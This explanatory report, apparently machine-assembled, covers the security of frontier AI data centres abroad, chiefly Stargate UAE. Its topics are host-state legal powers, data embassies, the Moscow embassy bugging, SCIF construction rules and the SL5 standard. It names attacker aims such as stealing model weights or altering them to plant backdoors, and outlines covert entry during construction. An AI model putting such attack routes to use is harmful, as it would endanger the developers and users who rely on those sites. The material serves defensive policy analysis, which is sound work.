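# Security of frontier AI data centres built abroad: why control of the site is hard to guarantee

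## Who controls what at a foreign AI data centre, and what an attacker wants there

A frontier AI data centre is a facility whose chips train or run the most capable AI models. Training produces a model, and inference runs the finished model to answer requests or do research. These sites often draw hundreds of megawatts of electricity, and the largest planned ones will draw several gigawatts. American companies develop most of the leading models, but they now plan some of their biggest sites in other countries, mainly for power, money and speed.

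Building a data centre abroad divides control that a company could mostly take for granted at home. The host state, the country where the data centre stands, makes the law. Local firms may own the land and supply the electricity. The operator, the company that runs the machines from day to day, may be neither the builder of the site nor the developer of the models. Security depends on site control, the practical power to decide who and what enters, and to detect and stop anyone who enters without permission. It is often unclear who has that power at a foreign site. The home state, the country whose companies supply the models and chips (usually the United States), cannot simply send its own police.

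### What the buildings contain

The most important machines in an AI data centre are AI accelerators, chips that do the arithmetic of neural networks very fast and in parallel. A server pairs several of them with an ordinary processor, which loads data and starts jobs. A frontier model is too big for one accelerator, so engineers split it across many, connected by fast chip-to-chip links. A separate network connects the racks to storage and the outside world. The site also needs transformers and backup generators for power, and pumps and chillers for cooling. An attacker can take a large cluster offline by disabling the cooling, the transformers or the generators, according to *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Brookings.

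Encryption can protect a model stored on a disk or sent over a cable. But as Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) point out in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the chips need the data unencrypted while they compute with it. Someone with physical access to a running machine therefore poses a different threat from a remote hacker.

### What is worth stealing or breaking

The obvious target is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies them can run the model without training it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND (2024), cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated half a cent or less to generate about 750 words with a finished model. Both models are old now, but the gap between training and running costs explains why a thief would rather copy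 a model than train one. To run the copy, the thief also needs to know the model's architecture, which RAND thought might be inferable from the weights.

The large size of model weights helps the defender. According to RAND, frontier models are terabytes in size. One terabyte takes a little over two hours to send at one gigabit per second, and about three months at one megabit per second. Thiergart and colleagues want to exploit this with hardware that caps the rate at which data can leave the machines holding the weights, so that a theft would take too long even if nobody noticed it. The cap would not stop someone from carrying out a drive.

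Research secrets are harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), covers the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better. These sit in source code, documents, messages and people's heads, and a few lines of code or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to give one away. The study identifies 44 ways to attack them. How many such secrets reach a foreign site depends on the work done there. A site that only serves a finished model needs the weights and the serving software, while a training site also needs training code and experimental results. If AI models do much of the research themselves, which is the case Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind, the secrets would pass through the site's machines even if no human researcher ever went there.

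The accelerators themselves are worth stealing. The United States restricts their export, and diversion (transferring controlled chips to a country or user not allowed to have them) can pay well. Brookings notes that some data-centre chips, such as Nvidia's H100 and H200, are small enough to smuggle, while the far larger Cerebras WSE-3 is much harder to steal.

An attacker may prefer to alter training data or weights rather than steal them. Such changes can give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. Covert access also lets an intruder read what users send, which could be a great deal at the Abu Dhabi cluster described below. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that the cluster will let every government agency and commercial institution in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) connect to the most advanced models. Thiergart and colleagues also list a model's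 outputs as an asset, since a rival can train an imitation on them.

Finally, an attacker may only want to shut the site down. An outage is visible at once, whereas theft and tampering can stay hidden for years while the owner keeps a working model. That visibility may be part of the appeal for a government that wants to send a signal.

### Stargate UAE

The main test of all this is in Abu Dhabi, where the American and Emirati presidents unveiled a planned 5-gigawatt, 10-square-mile UAE–US AI Campus in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce described it as the largest outside the United States (*UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). At full capacity, it could use power equal to a quarter of current demand (Zanon, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, 2026).

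Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster, is the first part of the campus. It is named after Stargate, a venture of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank to build AI infrastructure. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), puts its cost at $30 billion. In *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), the partners state that the Emirati AI company G42 builds the cluster, OpenAI and Oracle operate it, Nvidia supplies its Grace Blackwell GB300 systems, and Cisco contributes networking and security. SoftBank also takes part, but the partners don't specify its role. G42 also funds the project, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and G42 will build massive AI data center in Abu Dhabi*.

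As of 9 December 2026, nobody had reported any of this capacity in operation. Khazna, G42's data-centre company, had just finished two buildings meant for the first 200 megawatts, and the site was entering commissioning, when engineers test power, cooling and equipment before handing a facility over. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* and MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026) both describe the site at this stage. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* gives a higher figure of 500 megawatts coming online in 2026, but neither the launch statement nor Khazna's announcement supports it. The embassy also quotes the ambassador's confirmation in May 2026 that a first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had reached the country, but it does not name a site. The later phases may change because the UAE began to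 reconsider the single-campus layout after Iranian attacks in 2026.

The table below combines these accounts. Its last column lists what the partners' and governments' announcements leave out.

| Function | Who, as far as the announcements go | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Land | A site in the emirate of Abu Dhabi | The landowner and the terms of any lease |
| Money | G42 | Any share paid by the other partners |
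| Construction | G42, through Khazna | Contractors and subcontractors |
| Chips | Nvidia as supplier | Who owns the chips after delivery |
| Network | Cisco as supplier | Who administers it |
| Operation | OpenAI and Oracle | How the two divide the work, and who employs the technicians |
| Guarding | Nobody named | The guard force, its employer and its legal powers |
| Power | Nuclear, solar and gas | The utility, and who can switch the supply off |
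| Models | OpenAI, the only partner known mainly for developing frontier models | Which models will run there, and whether their weights will be stored on site |

The announcements don't specify who controls entry to the building. "Operated by OpenAI and Oracle" may mean that the two companies control both the machines and physical access, or only the machines. The announcements also give the US government no role in guarding the site. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* presents the project as developed in coordination with Washington, and the Commerce Department described joint work on checking who uses the computing power, which is separate from checking who enters the site. The plan reserves that computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers.

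The builder is also hard to separate from the host state. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. An ordinary contractor might resist a request from the local security services, but G42 seems very unlikely to, and it would probably help them without being asked.

The parties also have financial ties. OpenAI has signed agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, its state investors and energy companies, and funds from the region have reportedly discussed joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). If those talks succeed, OpenAI could depend on Emirati institutions as builder, customer and investor at once, and might hesitate to reject a contractor it distrusts. Brookings makes the same point about countries, arguing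 that once much of America's AI capacity is abroad, the host gains leverage that the United States would struggle to shed, because moving a data centre is so expensive.

### Three ways a host state can endanger a site

A host state can attack the site, fail to keep another state out, or cooperate with another state. These threats call for different defences, though people tend to group them as "foreign risk".

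If the host government is the attacker, it starts with advantages that no outsider has. It may already know the floor plan and be able to send in inspectors, and someone in the government may own the firm that poured the concrete. But the host also has an interest in not attacking. The UAE, for example, agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for advanced chips, and it would risk losing that supply if it were caught stealing. That risk is a serious deterrent to anything the host expects to be caught doing, but a much weaker one when it expects to stay hidden. Governments can also change their minds well within the life of a building.

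A loyal host can also fail to protect the site. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The following month Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target. A third country's intelligence service could also get past a loyal host, more quietly, by recruiting a maintenance worker. Against these threats the host's police, border controls and air defences help the defender, so the operator should want more of them around the site.

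The UAE's promise about China addresses the danger that a host will cooperate with another state. The host could hand over chips, share a copy of the weights, or just look away while the other state's agents work. One well-placed official could be enough, even if cooperation were not national policy. Complicity and failure can look identical from outside, because in both cases a third country's agent got in and the guards did not stop him. The operator would probably have to rely on the host's own investigators to find out which it was, and it would also have to worry about any extra guards it had welcomed as protection against Iran.

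### The security levels and the SL5 standard

The protection needed depends on the attacker. The usual yardstick is the set of five security levels in RAND's 2024 report, each defined by the strongest attacker that a system at that level can probably stop. The report drew on interviews with 32 experts and set out 38 distinct ways to steal weights.

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
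| SL2 | Professional hackers who take opportunities as they come |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state cyber organisations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations |

An SL5 system "could plausibly" hold, a weaker claim than "probably". In *Security*, an undated talk, the head of the SL5 Task Force estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4.

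The scale fits foreign sites imperfectly. RAND limited it to the theft of weights, so it doesn't cover sabotage, outages or research secrets. It also grades attackers by skill and resources, but a host state can manage with much less of both. A country with a middling cyber service could do things at a building on its own soil that a far stronger service could not do from abroad.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart and colleagues, version 0.1, March 2026) is a first attempt to turn the top security level into concrete requirements. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025 that brings together security staff from AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. The draft assumes an attacker with about 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, several years to work, and a budget of up to $1 billion. It covers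 sabotage as well as theft, because it aims to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of models, research, inputs and outputs.

It contains 43 controls in ten families, written as additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. They describe a network with no outside connection, an even more isolated enclave for the machines that hold the weights, and buildings that follow US rules for rooms where people handle highly classified information. The authors focused on measures that take years to prepare, such as construction, chip design and staff vetting, and left most ordinary controls to later versions.

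The draft has no section on sites abroad. It leaves open how to screen non-US citizens and staff at international offices to an equivalent standard. It also allows a company to certify its own building, but leaves open whether that certification means much. It is firmer on timing and warns that nobody can add these protections at short notice. Work on Stargate UAE began in 2025, before the draft existed, and the partners' launch statement does not specify a security level for the buildings that Khazna has now finished.

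## What the host state can do through law, police and utilities

Because the host state makes the law, its police can search a foreign-owned data centre, its regulators can inspect it, and its utilities can cut it off. Brookings warns that governments may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or alter their operations, and that even the laws of close allies don't always fit American interests. An official who uses such a power may be doing their job, so an operator will often find it hard to refuse or to tell whether the official has another purpose.

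### Powers over a commercial site

Police usually need a warrant or an emergency to enter a business, but fire, building and labour inspectors may need neither. In Saudi Arabia, at least two regulators would have a routine reason to visit: the Communications, Space and Technology Commission, which oversees data centres and cloud computing, and the National Cybersecurity Authority, which enforces security rules. *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, by the law firm CMS, describes both as active in compliance checks and incident response. The country also consulted from April to June 2026 on a Responsible AI Policy with registration and audit duties for private companies, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026).

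An inspector would be more likely to ask for a network diagram, a staff list and a tour than for model weights, but all three would help someone plan a later break-in. The operator can escort inspectors and record what they touch, though it can't easily turn away people whose approval it needs to stay open.

The host government can also demand information or help without visiting the site. A court or ministry could order the operator to hand over user records or encryption keys, or to connect a security service's equipment to the network. It might address the order to a local employee, threaten him with prison and forbid him to tell head office. The best defence is probably to ensure that nobody on site can comply, for instance by keeping the keys in the home state, though this protects stored data better than data in use. The host can also approach another company instead of the operator.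 The UAE, for example, could ask Khazna for the drawings of Stargate UAE.

Seizure can also be lawful. Article 21 of the UAE's constitution and Article 18 of Saudi Arabia's Basic Law protect private property, but both let the state take it in the public interest if it pays fair compensation. The owner of a nationalised data centre might be able to contest little except the price. A government could achieve much the same effect less conspicuously by suspending an operating licence, freezing bank accounts or holding servers as evidence in a criminal case. Any of these could give it control of the chips. It could also get the model weights if staff didn't have time to erase them or cut off access to the decryption keys.

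The host state can also act more slowly, through visas and customs. It can delay or refuse entry and residence permits for the operator's engineers until the operator has to hire locally. Customs officers can hold spare parts at the airport, which delays repairs and leaves the parts outside the operator's control for days. The operator would struggle to prove that any single delay was deliberate.

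The host state can also cut off a site's power, water or fibre, which is a cruder form of control. Backup generators run only as long as fuel arrives, and the fuel trucks use the host's roads. A gas plant on the site would help, but it needs a pipeline. If the cooling depends on a steady supply of water, cutting that supply will eventually stop the chips too. Cutting the fibre would stop the site from serving customers, though a training run could in principle continue if everything it needed was already inside. A power cut might also provide cover for entry, because electricians and firefighters have good reason to come in after one.

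### Leases, embassies, bases and data embassies

States have long made agreements that limit what a host may do on a given site. The table compares an ordinary lease with three stronger arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who may enter | What happens in a dispute | How the host can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lease | The tenant's guests, plus police and inspectors under local law | Local courts, or commercial arbitration if the contract provides for it | Withdraw the licence, expropriate, or let the lease run out |
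| Embassy | Host officials only with the consent of the head of mission | Diplomacy, or the International Court of Justice if both states have accepted its authority | Expel staff or break off relations |
| Military base under a status-of-forces agreement | The visiting force usually polices the base, and the agreement settles the host's access | Usually negotiation between the two governments | Withdraw consent, often with a notice period |
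| Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg | Luxembourg's officials only with Estonia's approval, which the treaty presumes in an emergency | Negotiation, then binding arbitration | Give 24 months' notice |

The partners in Stargate UAE have not announced any diplomatic or military status for the site, so an ordinary commercial arrangement seems most likely. In that case, the operator's contract does not bind the police, though it may bind the landlord.

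An embassy has much stronger protection. Under Article 22 of the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, its premises are "inviolable". The host's agents may not enter without the consent of the head of mission, and the host has a special duty to protect the building against intrusion or damage. The international lawyer Eileen Denza explains in *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, an introductory note for the United Nations, that the rule has no exception for emergencies. Contrary to a common belief, the embassy remains on the host's soil. Article 21 describes the premises as property that the foreign state acquires on the host's territory.

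The host may also expel any member of the mission's staff without giving a reason, limit the mission's size, and refuse to allow offices in other towns. These rules make it hard to protect a large AI cluster by calling it part of the American embassy. The Convention covers buildings "used for the purposes of the mission", which it lists as tasks such as negotiating, reporting home and promoting friendly relations. A building used to sell computing power to companies would not fit that description well. The host would also have to agree to an embassy building that uses a gigawatt of electricity.

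Military bases differ because the visiting state can bring armed people. A status-of-forces agreement sets out the legal position of foreign troops, and a separate agreement may cover the base itself. The 1951 agreement among NATO members lets visiting units police the premises they occupy, and gives the sending state the first right to try its soldiers for offences committed on duty. Members settle disputes over it by negotiation, not in an outside court. Soldiers at the gate can delay an intruder long enough for others to destroy what is inside. But they need the host's consent to be there. In 2005 Uzbekistan gave American forces 180 days to leave their air base at Karshi-Khanabad, and they left.

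Company security guards at American-backed data centres in the Gulf have none of the privileges that a status-of-forces agreement gives to troops. War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) likens these data centres to military bases because both project American power, but it also stresses that the Gulf deals are commercial and regulatory arrangements rather than treaties. To get the same privileges as troops have at a base, the United States would probably have to station forces at the site or run it as a government facility, and the host would have to agree.

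A data embassy looks like the closest precedent. Estonia signed a treaty with Luxembourg in June 2017 to keep copies of important state data and systems there. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the premises without approval from Estonia's representative. The equipment is immune from legal process, the data has the status of Estonian state archives, and Luxembourg must protect the site as well as it protects its own. If negotiation fails to settle a dispute, each state appoints an arbitrator, those two choose a third, and the panel's decision is final.

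The label "embassy" is misleading, though. Luxembourg's government told parliament, when submitting the treaty for approval, that the centre is not legally an embassy and that the Vienna Convention does not apply (Chambre des Députés, *Projet de loi portant approbation*, 2017). The abstract of a paper by the legal scholar Mando Rachovitsa describes the treaty as giving the centre diplomatic status (Legal Theory Blog, *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model*, 2026). Both descriptions can be right if that status comes only from the treaty, which copies many of the Convention's protections.

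The treaty between Estonia and Luxembourg gives no immunity to people, so Luxembourg's police could arrest a technician on his way home even though they could not enter the server room. Estonia is also presumed to consent to entry in a fire or another emergency that calls for immediate protective measures. That is sensible when the host is friendly, but a hostile host that controlled the power and water could create an emergency to justify entry.

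Estonia also asked for much less than an AI company would need. It rents a dedicated space from Luxembourg, a fellow member of the European Union and NATO, and stores its own government's records there. The immunities cover Estonian state property. An American company's chips and model weights would not count as state property or state archives, so a treaty for a frontier AI data centre would have to extend such protections to private assets. *Data embassies*, an article by Nighat Nighat in Internet Policy Review, describes the model as a bet that legal jurisdiction can substitute for physical control. Estonia has had little reason to regret that bet, but Luxembourg would gain little from taking records such as Estonia's land registry.

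### Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law

Saudi Arabia has proposed offering companies something similar. Its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation in April 2025. The draft mainly concerns hosting foreign data. It would create three kinds of hub, which the law firm Pinsent Masons describes in *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with 'AI hub' law*.

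- A private hub would host only a foreign government's data and services. Its staff, premises, communications and equipment would have immunities, which the two governments would define in a bilateral agreement.
- An extended hub would let a foreign operator host data under foreign law. It would also need a bilateral agreement, and the foreign government would have to guarantee that the operator followed the rules.
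- In a virtual hub, a service provider could place its customers' content under the courts and authorities of another country, provided that the customer was based or incorporated there.

A company such as OpenAI would probably want an extended hub, or to be a customer of a virtual one. But the draft offers immunity for staff and premises only in a private hub. Jurisdiction over a server's content gives less protection if local police can still physically reach the server.

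The draft also gives the state several exceptions. In a virtual hub, the authorities could act if they reasonably considered that hosting the content might harm the kingdom or another state. The Council of Ministers could end any hub agreement to protect safety, national security or sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations ended. The law's protections would then normally last another 120 days, compared with 24 months for Estonia. In 120 days, a company could copy its data elsewhere, but it would be very unlikely to find another gigawatt of computing power.

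The Saudi law does not appear to be in force. CMS describes it as a draft that has not been enacted. DGA Group does not include it among the AI and data instruments that Saudi Arabia issued or consulted on in the first half of 2026, and Internet Policy Review still called it a draft on 27 August. Bahrain has had a data embassy law since 2018. *If Compute is the New Oil, War in the Gulf Significantly Raises the Stakes*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions proposals for "digital embassies" in the UAE, but Stargate UAE's partners have not announced that it will become one.

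### The American embassy in Tehran

Even a treaty in force depends on the host state to carry it out. Iran was a party to the Vienna Convention when about 500 demonstrators climbed the fence of the American embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979. Iranian police looked on, and the government did not send the help that embassy staff requested. The guards were not allowed to use their firearms, so they resisted with tear gas while other staff burned secret documents. The demonstrators took about 90 people hostage, 66 of them American, and held 52 of the Americans for 444 days.

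The United States sued Iran at the International Court of Justice, which ruled in its favour on 24 May 1980. In *Case Concerning United States Diplomatic and Consular Staff in Tehran*, the court found that Iran had violated its obligations and was still doing so. It ordered Iran to release the hostages immediately, hand the embassy to a protecting power (a third country that looks after another's interests), and make reparation.

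The court held Iran responsible for failing to stop the attackers, although it did not treat the first assault as an act of the Iranian state. It also held Iran responsible for later approving the occupation and keeping it going. If a treaty gave a data centre the same protection, the home state could win a case by showing that the host had failed to take appropriate steps to keep intruders out, without proving that the host had sent them.

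But the court had no means of enforcing its orders, and Iran kept the hostages for almost eight more months. They left on 20 January 1981, a day after Algeria brokered a settlement in which the United States promised to stay out of Iran's internal affairs and to lift its freeze on Iranian assets. Denza credits the judgment with helping the United States keep international support and secure the release. It may have helped, but unlike the frozen assets, it didn't give Iran anything to gain from a deal. A stolen model would be harder to recover than a hostage, because no court could be sure the thief had returned every copy.

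Host states generally obey the rules protecting embassies, and Denza calls the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran a striking exception. After someone inside the Libyan mission in London shot and killed a policewoman, Britain broke off relations but still let everyone in the building leave under immunity. Denza attributes this obedience partly to reciprocity, since every government has its own diplomats abroad, who are "in a sense hostages" to its good behaviour.

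Data centres lack that symmetry, because the UAE has no frontier AI cluster in the United States that American police could interfere with in return. Its promised investments in American data centres may partly substitute for one, since Washington could freeze them much as it froze Iran's assets.

### What a host would lose by breaking its word

The main reply to these worries is that a host has too much to lose. CSIS describes an "asymmetric interdependence" in which the United States relies on the Gulf to expand AI quickly, while the Gulf states rely on American technology to diversify away from oil. A government that broke its word could lose future chips, foreign investors and American military protection.

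Whether the threat of punishment deters the host depends on the offence. Suppose the host gains G from breaking its word and loses L if punished. Let p be the chance that the home state discovers the breach and can attribute it to the host, and q the chance that it then imposes the punishment. A host that weighs only these things will keep its word if p × q × L is greater than G.

Deterrence is most likely to work against open seizure. Everyone would know about the seizure within hours, so the probability of detection, p, is practically 1. If the probability of punishment after detection, q, is 0.8, the punishment only has to be 1.25 times as large as the host's gain. That gain may not be large either, because the seized cluster would soon need spare parts, software updates and new chips from the US. The UAE would have to be very desperate, or already at odds with Washington, to consider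 seizure worthwhile.

Covert copying is much harder to deter. If the host sees a 5% chance of exposure, and a 50% chance that Washington would then act on what would probably be disputed evidence, the threatened loss must be 40 times the gain to deter it. These numbers are illustrative, but the low chance of exposure is realistic. In 2024 the semiconductor researcher Konstantin Pilz told the AI news site Transformer that China would find it a lot easier to steal models trained abroad, partly because the United States has less intelligence capability there to investigate and prevent theft.

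A host government still has reasons not to copy the weights. It would have to keep the copy secret for years, and a defector or leaked document could expose it at any time. It may also gain little from an illicit copy if it can already buy access to the model, especially if a better model comes out six months later. These reasons are weaker if the host wants a model without the developer's restrictions or wants to trade the copy to another state. On balance, the host's fear of punishment seems too weak a deterrent to justify leaving weights where the host could copy them undetected.

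Petty pressure is also hard to deter, even when the operator can see it. The United States is unlikely to stop chip exports over a slow visa office or a third fire inspection in a month, so a host could use many such measures to win a bigger role for its own contractors. War on the Rocks proposes contracts that automatically cut a partner's computing power if restricted companies or people gain access. Automatic penalties would raise q for the breaches they cover, but someone would still have to detect each breach.

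Bargaining power can also shift to the host after construction. Before work starts, the company can threaten to build elsewhere. Once it has sunk its money into land, halls and substations, that threat is less convincing and the host can ask for better terms. Economists call this the "obsolescing bargain", and mines and oil fields are the classic examples. AI data centres fit this pattern only partly. The chips are a large part of the cost and can in principle be moved out of the country, if the host's customs service allows it. They also age quickly, so a host that wants a modern cluster needs new American chips every few years, which gives some leverage back to the United States.

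The American advantage could shrink if the Gulf found another supplier. CSIS considers China a viable alternative for Saudi Arabia and the UAE, with less advanced technology but looser controls on chip exports and strong open models. The advantage could also shrink if American companies came to depend on the Gulf sites, because punishing the host would then hurt the American AI industry, and the host would know it. Brookings draws an imperfect analogy with Taiwan, where the concentration of advanced chipmaking has created a similar dependence. It warns that concentrating training clusters abroad could lead the United States to make new commitments to defend them. The host could then count on American protection even after a serious quarrel, because the United States would be protecting its own computers.

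## Controlling who enters the site, from construction to maintenance

A host that wants to copy model weights unnoticed needs a way into the building. The easiest time to prepare one is before the operator moves in, when many labourers and suppliers pass through the site and it does not yet hold anything worth stealing. The table covers the stages of a data centre's life, from survey to disposal.

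| Stage | Who is present | What they could hide, alter or observe |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Surveyors, ground engineers, utility planners | Learn the layout early, or steer the project towards a plot that is easy to watch |
| Foundations and structure | Labourers, concrete and steel suppliers | Hide devices in the structure, or leave tunnels and empty ducts for later use |
| Fitting out | Electricians, cooling engineers, cable and alarm installers | Tap cables, or weaken locks, cameras and alarms |
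| Delivery of servers | Drivers, customs officers, warehouse staff, installers | Swap or alter equipment, and record which chips arrived |
| Daily operation | Technicians, cleaners, guards, visitors | Plant a device, watch screens, learn the guards' routine |
| Repair | Manufacturers' engineers, short-term contractors | Bring in altered parts and take out failed ones |
| Disposal | Hauliers, recyclers | Recover data from old drives, or resell chips recorded as scrap |

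*Data Center Security Principles*, published by the Security Industry Association, a trade body, recommends that security staff help choose the site before anyone buys land or signs a lease. It advises them to consider the neighbours and the jurisdiction, because making up for a bad location later can be very expensive. The association's *Data Center Security Report* (2025) puts security at about 5% of construction costs and describes it as often the first item cut when budgets are tight, although data centres cut it less often than other industries do.

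### The American embassy in Moscow

The best-known example of what a host can do during construction is the American embassy in Moscow. In 1969 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange sites for new embassies in their capitals. A 1972 agreement had the Soviets supply the materials and build the foundations and structure of the American office building, as U.S. Embassy Moscow's *About the Embassy* explains. The Americans would direct the remaining work and finish the inside of the top four floors with workers and materials they chose. The Soviets would still have made the beams and floors around the most sensitive offices, which were at the top, though the arrangement may have looked safe enough because the Americans would finish those floors themselves.

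Construction of the new US embassy in Moscow began in 1979. The Soviets cast concrete parts in their own factories with no Americans present. On site, 20 to 30 US Navy construction sailors watched 600 to 800 Soviet labourers, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Security at the United States Missions in Moscow* (1987). The American drawings named almost every office, so the Soviets knew which rooms mattered. A series of "mishaps" soon disabled the American cameras and perimeter sensors. The Soviets were far more careful at their own new embassy in Washington. They had about 30 people watching 100 American workers, accepted only concrete poured on site, and stopped work when they doubted a material.

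*Cleaning the Bug House* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2012) describes how Soviet workers hid listening devices where the US embassy's steel beams met and turned lengths of reinforcing steel into transmitters. They also threw loose diodes, wrenches and pipes into the concrete to confuse electronic scanners and metal detectors. Intelligence sources told the Los Angeles Times that whole pillars, door frames, walls and floors served as listening devices, and that hundreds of tiny bugs were decoys (*Tiny U.S. Embassy 'Bugs' Called Decoys for Big Ones*).

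American officials expected the Soviets to bug the US embassy being built in Moscow, but intelligence agencies believed they could let the Soviets build and then remove whatever they had planted. "We had a strategy for finding it," a State Department official said later, quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *The Crisis of Security at State*. In 1980 a KGB defector, Victor Sheymov, warned them to stop the construction. He said the KGB would put devices in the concrete and steel, and would also tunnel to the foundations to feed more devices up through the building later. Congressman Henry Hyde wrote in *Introduction to 'Embassy Moscow'* (1990) that independent confirmation came in 1982. Work continued until August 1985, when the building was about 65% complete.

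X-rays had missed the devices. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary who reviewed the building, said the Americans found them only with a new kind of detector, which he did not identify (Los Angeles Times, *Millions Needed to Salvage New U.S. Moscow Embassy*). Search teams then worked around the clock in silence because they assumed some bugs were live. They found a great many but could never show they had found them all. Engineers also worried that cutting devices out of the structure might weaken it.

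The Senate committee recommended demolition in 1987, while Schlesinger thought replacing the top three of the eight floors would be enough. Hyde's *Embassy Moscow* (1990) estimated the cost at $202 million for replacing three floors, $270 million for demolishing and rebuilding the whole office block, and up to $350 million for finishing it and adding a secure annex. In December 1991 the head of the KGB, Vadim Bakatin, gave the American ambassador the bugging plans and some of the devices. The ambassador told him that if the Americans used the building, people would believe the KGB had held back a quarter of the bugs.

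Russia agreed in 1992 to let Americans finish the embassy with American materials. Congress provided $240 million, nearly four times what the State Department had once budgeted for the office building, without adjusting for inflation. Contractors with top-secret clearances took the building down to its sixth-floor slab, then added four floors and a penthouse. Armed American guards escorted the materials from Finland. The new upper floors were used for sensitive work, and the old lower floors for the public and low-security work. The embassy opened in May 2000, almost 15 years after work had stopped, at a total cost of more than $370 million.

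A microphone would be less useful in a data centre than in an embassy, because it would mostly record fan noise. But a hidden tunnel or empty duct would be just as useful to an intruder, and a device near the power cables might pick up other signals. The American government could leave its embassy empty for years, whereas a company that found something suspicious in a finished hall would be under heavy pressure to carry on, because its chips lose value every month.

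The partners in Stargate UAE have not announced who, if anyone, monitored the construction of the first two buildings by Khazna on behalf of the American companies. The UAE is a partner of the United States, so there is no particular reason to think that its builders planted anything. But an inspection now, like the search in Moscow, could find a device but could not prove that the buildings contained none.

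### American rules for building secure rooms abroad

American rules are now meant to control construction from the beginning. Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705) governs how agencies build sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), which are rooms or buildings for handling highly classified information. *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (National Counterintelligence and Security Center, 2020) gives the details. These rules don't bind a company that builds a data centre for its own models, but they are a useful guide to what secure construction in another country involves.

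Before the agency awards a building contract, its site security manager must write a construction security plan, which an accrediting official approves. The plan covers workers, guards, materials and the handling of drawings. American citizens and firms normally do the general construction, but the official may allow foreign workers on a military site with extra precautions. Workers from countries that the State Department rates as the most serious technical threats may not take part at all.

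The rules are stricter for finish work, such as closing up walls, fitting boards and painting, because whoever closes a wall is the last person to see what is inside it. Only Americans with a secret clearance, or a top-secret clearance where the technical threat is high, may do this work.

Uncleared workers may do some of the other work if construction surveillance technicians watch them. The technicians are Americans with top-secret clearances who know the building trades and are trained in how people plant devices. In countries with a high technical threat, they start watching as soon as work begins on the public or office areas next to the SCIF. They also watch the points where cables and pipes enter the perimeter, and trenches while workers fill them in. Cleared American guards control the gates. Local guards may search people and bags under a cleared American's supervision, but they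 may not walk around the site alone.

Materials that nobody can inspect properly on arrival must come from a source the attacker could not predict, or be protected in transit. In the first case, cleared Americans pick goods at random from local suppliers' shelves, without giving notice or mentioning the SCIF, so a supplier can't prepare a special batch. In the second, a courier keeps the shipment in sight all the way, or it travels in a container that would reveal tampering. If the courier loses sight of the goods, nobody may use them in the SCIF. On site, everything for the SCIF, from bags of screws to air handlers, goes into a secure store, according to the Society of American Military Engineers' *Creating SCIFs That Secure and Inspire*.

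All of this depends on the host's consent. The Department of Defense's *UFC 4-010-05* (2023), its design manual for SCIFs, notes that status-of-forces and host-nation agreements also govern American military construction abroad. A company would have no such agreement. Even a routine customs inspection that opened a sealed container would make its contents unusable under the SCIF rules.

These protections are also hard to add later. A 2025 update to ICD 705 requires builders to put radio shielding into the walls, ceilings and doors of a SCIF. In *Leasing SCIF Space* (2025), the lawyer Briana Stolley warns that adding shielding to an existing building may cost more than rebuilding completely, and that accreditation typically takes 12 to 18 months. A company that already has its chips might have to store them during that time.

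### What the SL5 standard asks of the finished building

Thiergart and colleagues base the physical requirements of the SL5 standard on parts of ICD 705. Any machine that can reach protected information over the network must be in a "Red Zone", where the walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier. Pipes, ducts and cables must not leave gaps in it. The standard bans windows unless a safety code requires them, and any required windows must not open.

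A Red Zone also needs protection against emanations, the electromagnetic, electrical or acoustic signals that leak information from equipment. The US calls this protection TEMPEST. Radio shielding keeps electromagnetic signals inside, and dedicated power equipment stops an attacker from learning anything useful from the supply line. The racks that hold the most sensitive models get their own shielded enclosures.

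People enter through pairs of interlocking doors, which stop anyone from slipping in behind a colleague. At least two people with the company's highest clearance must be present at all times and must escort everyone else, including maintenance engineers.

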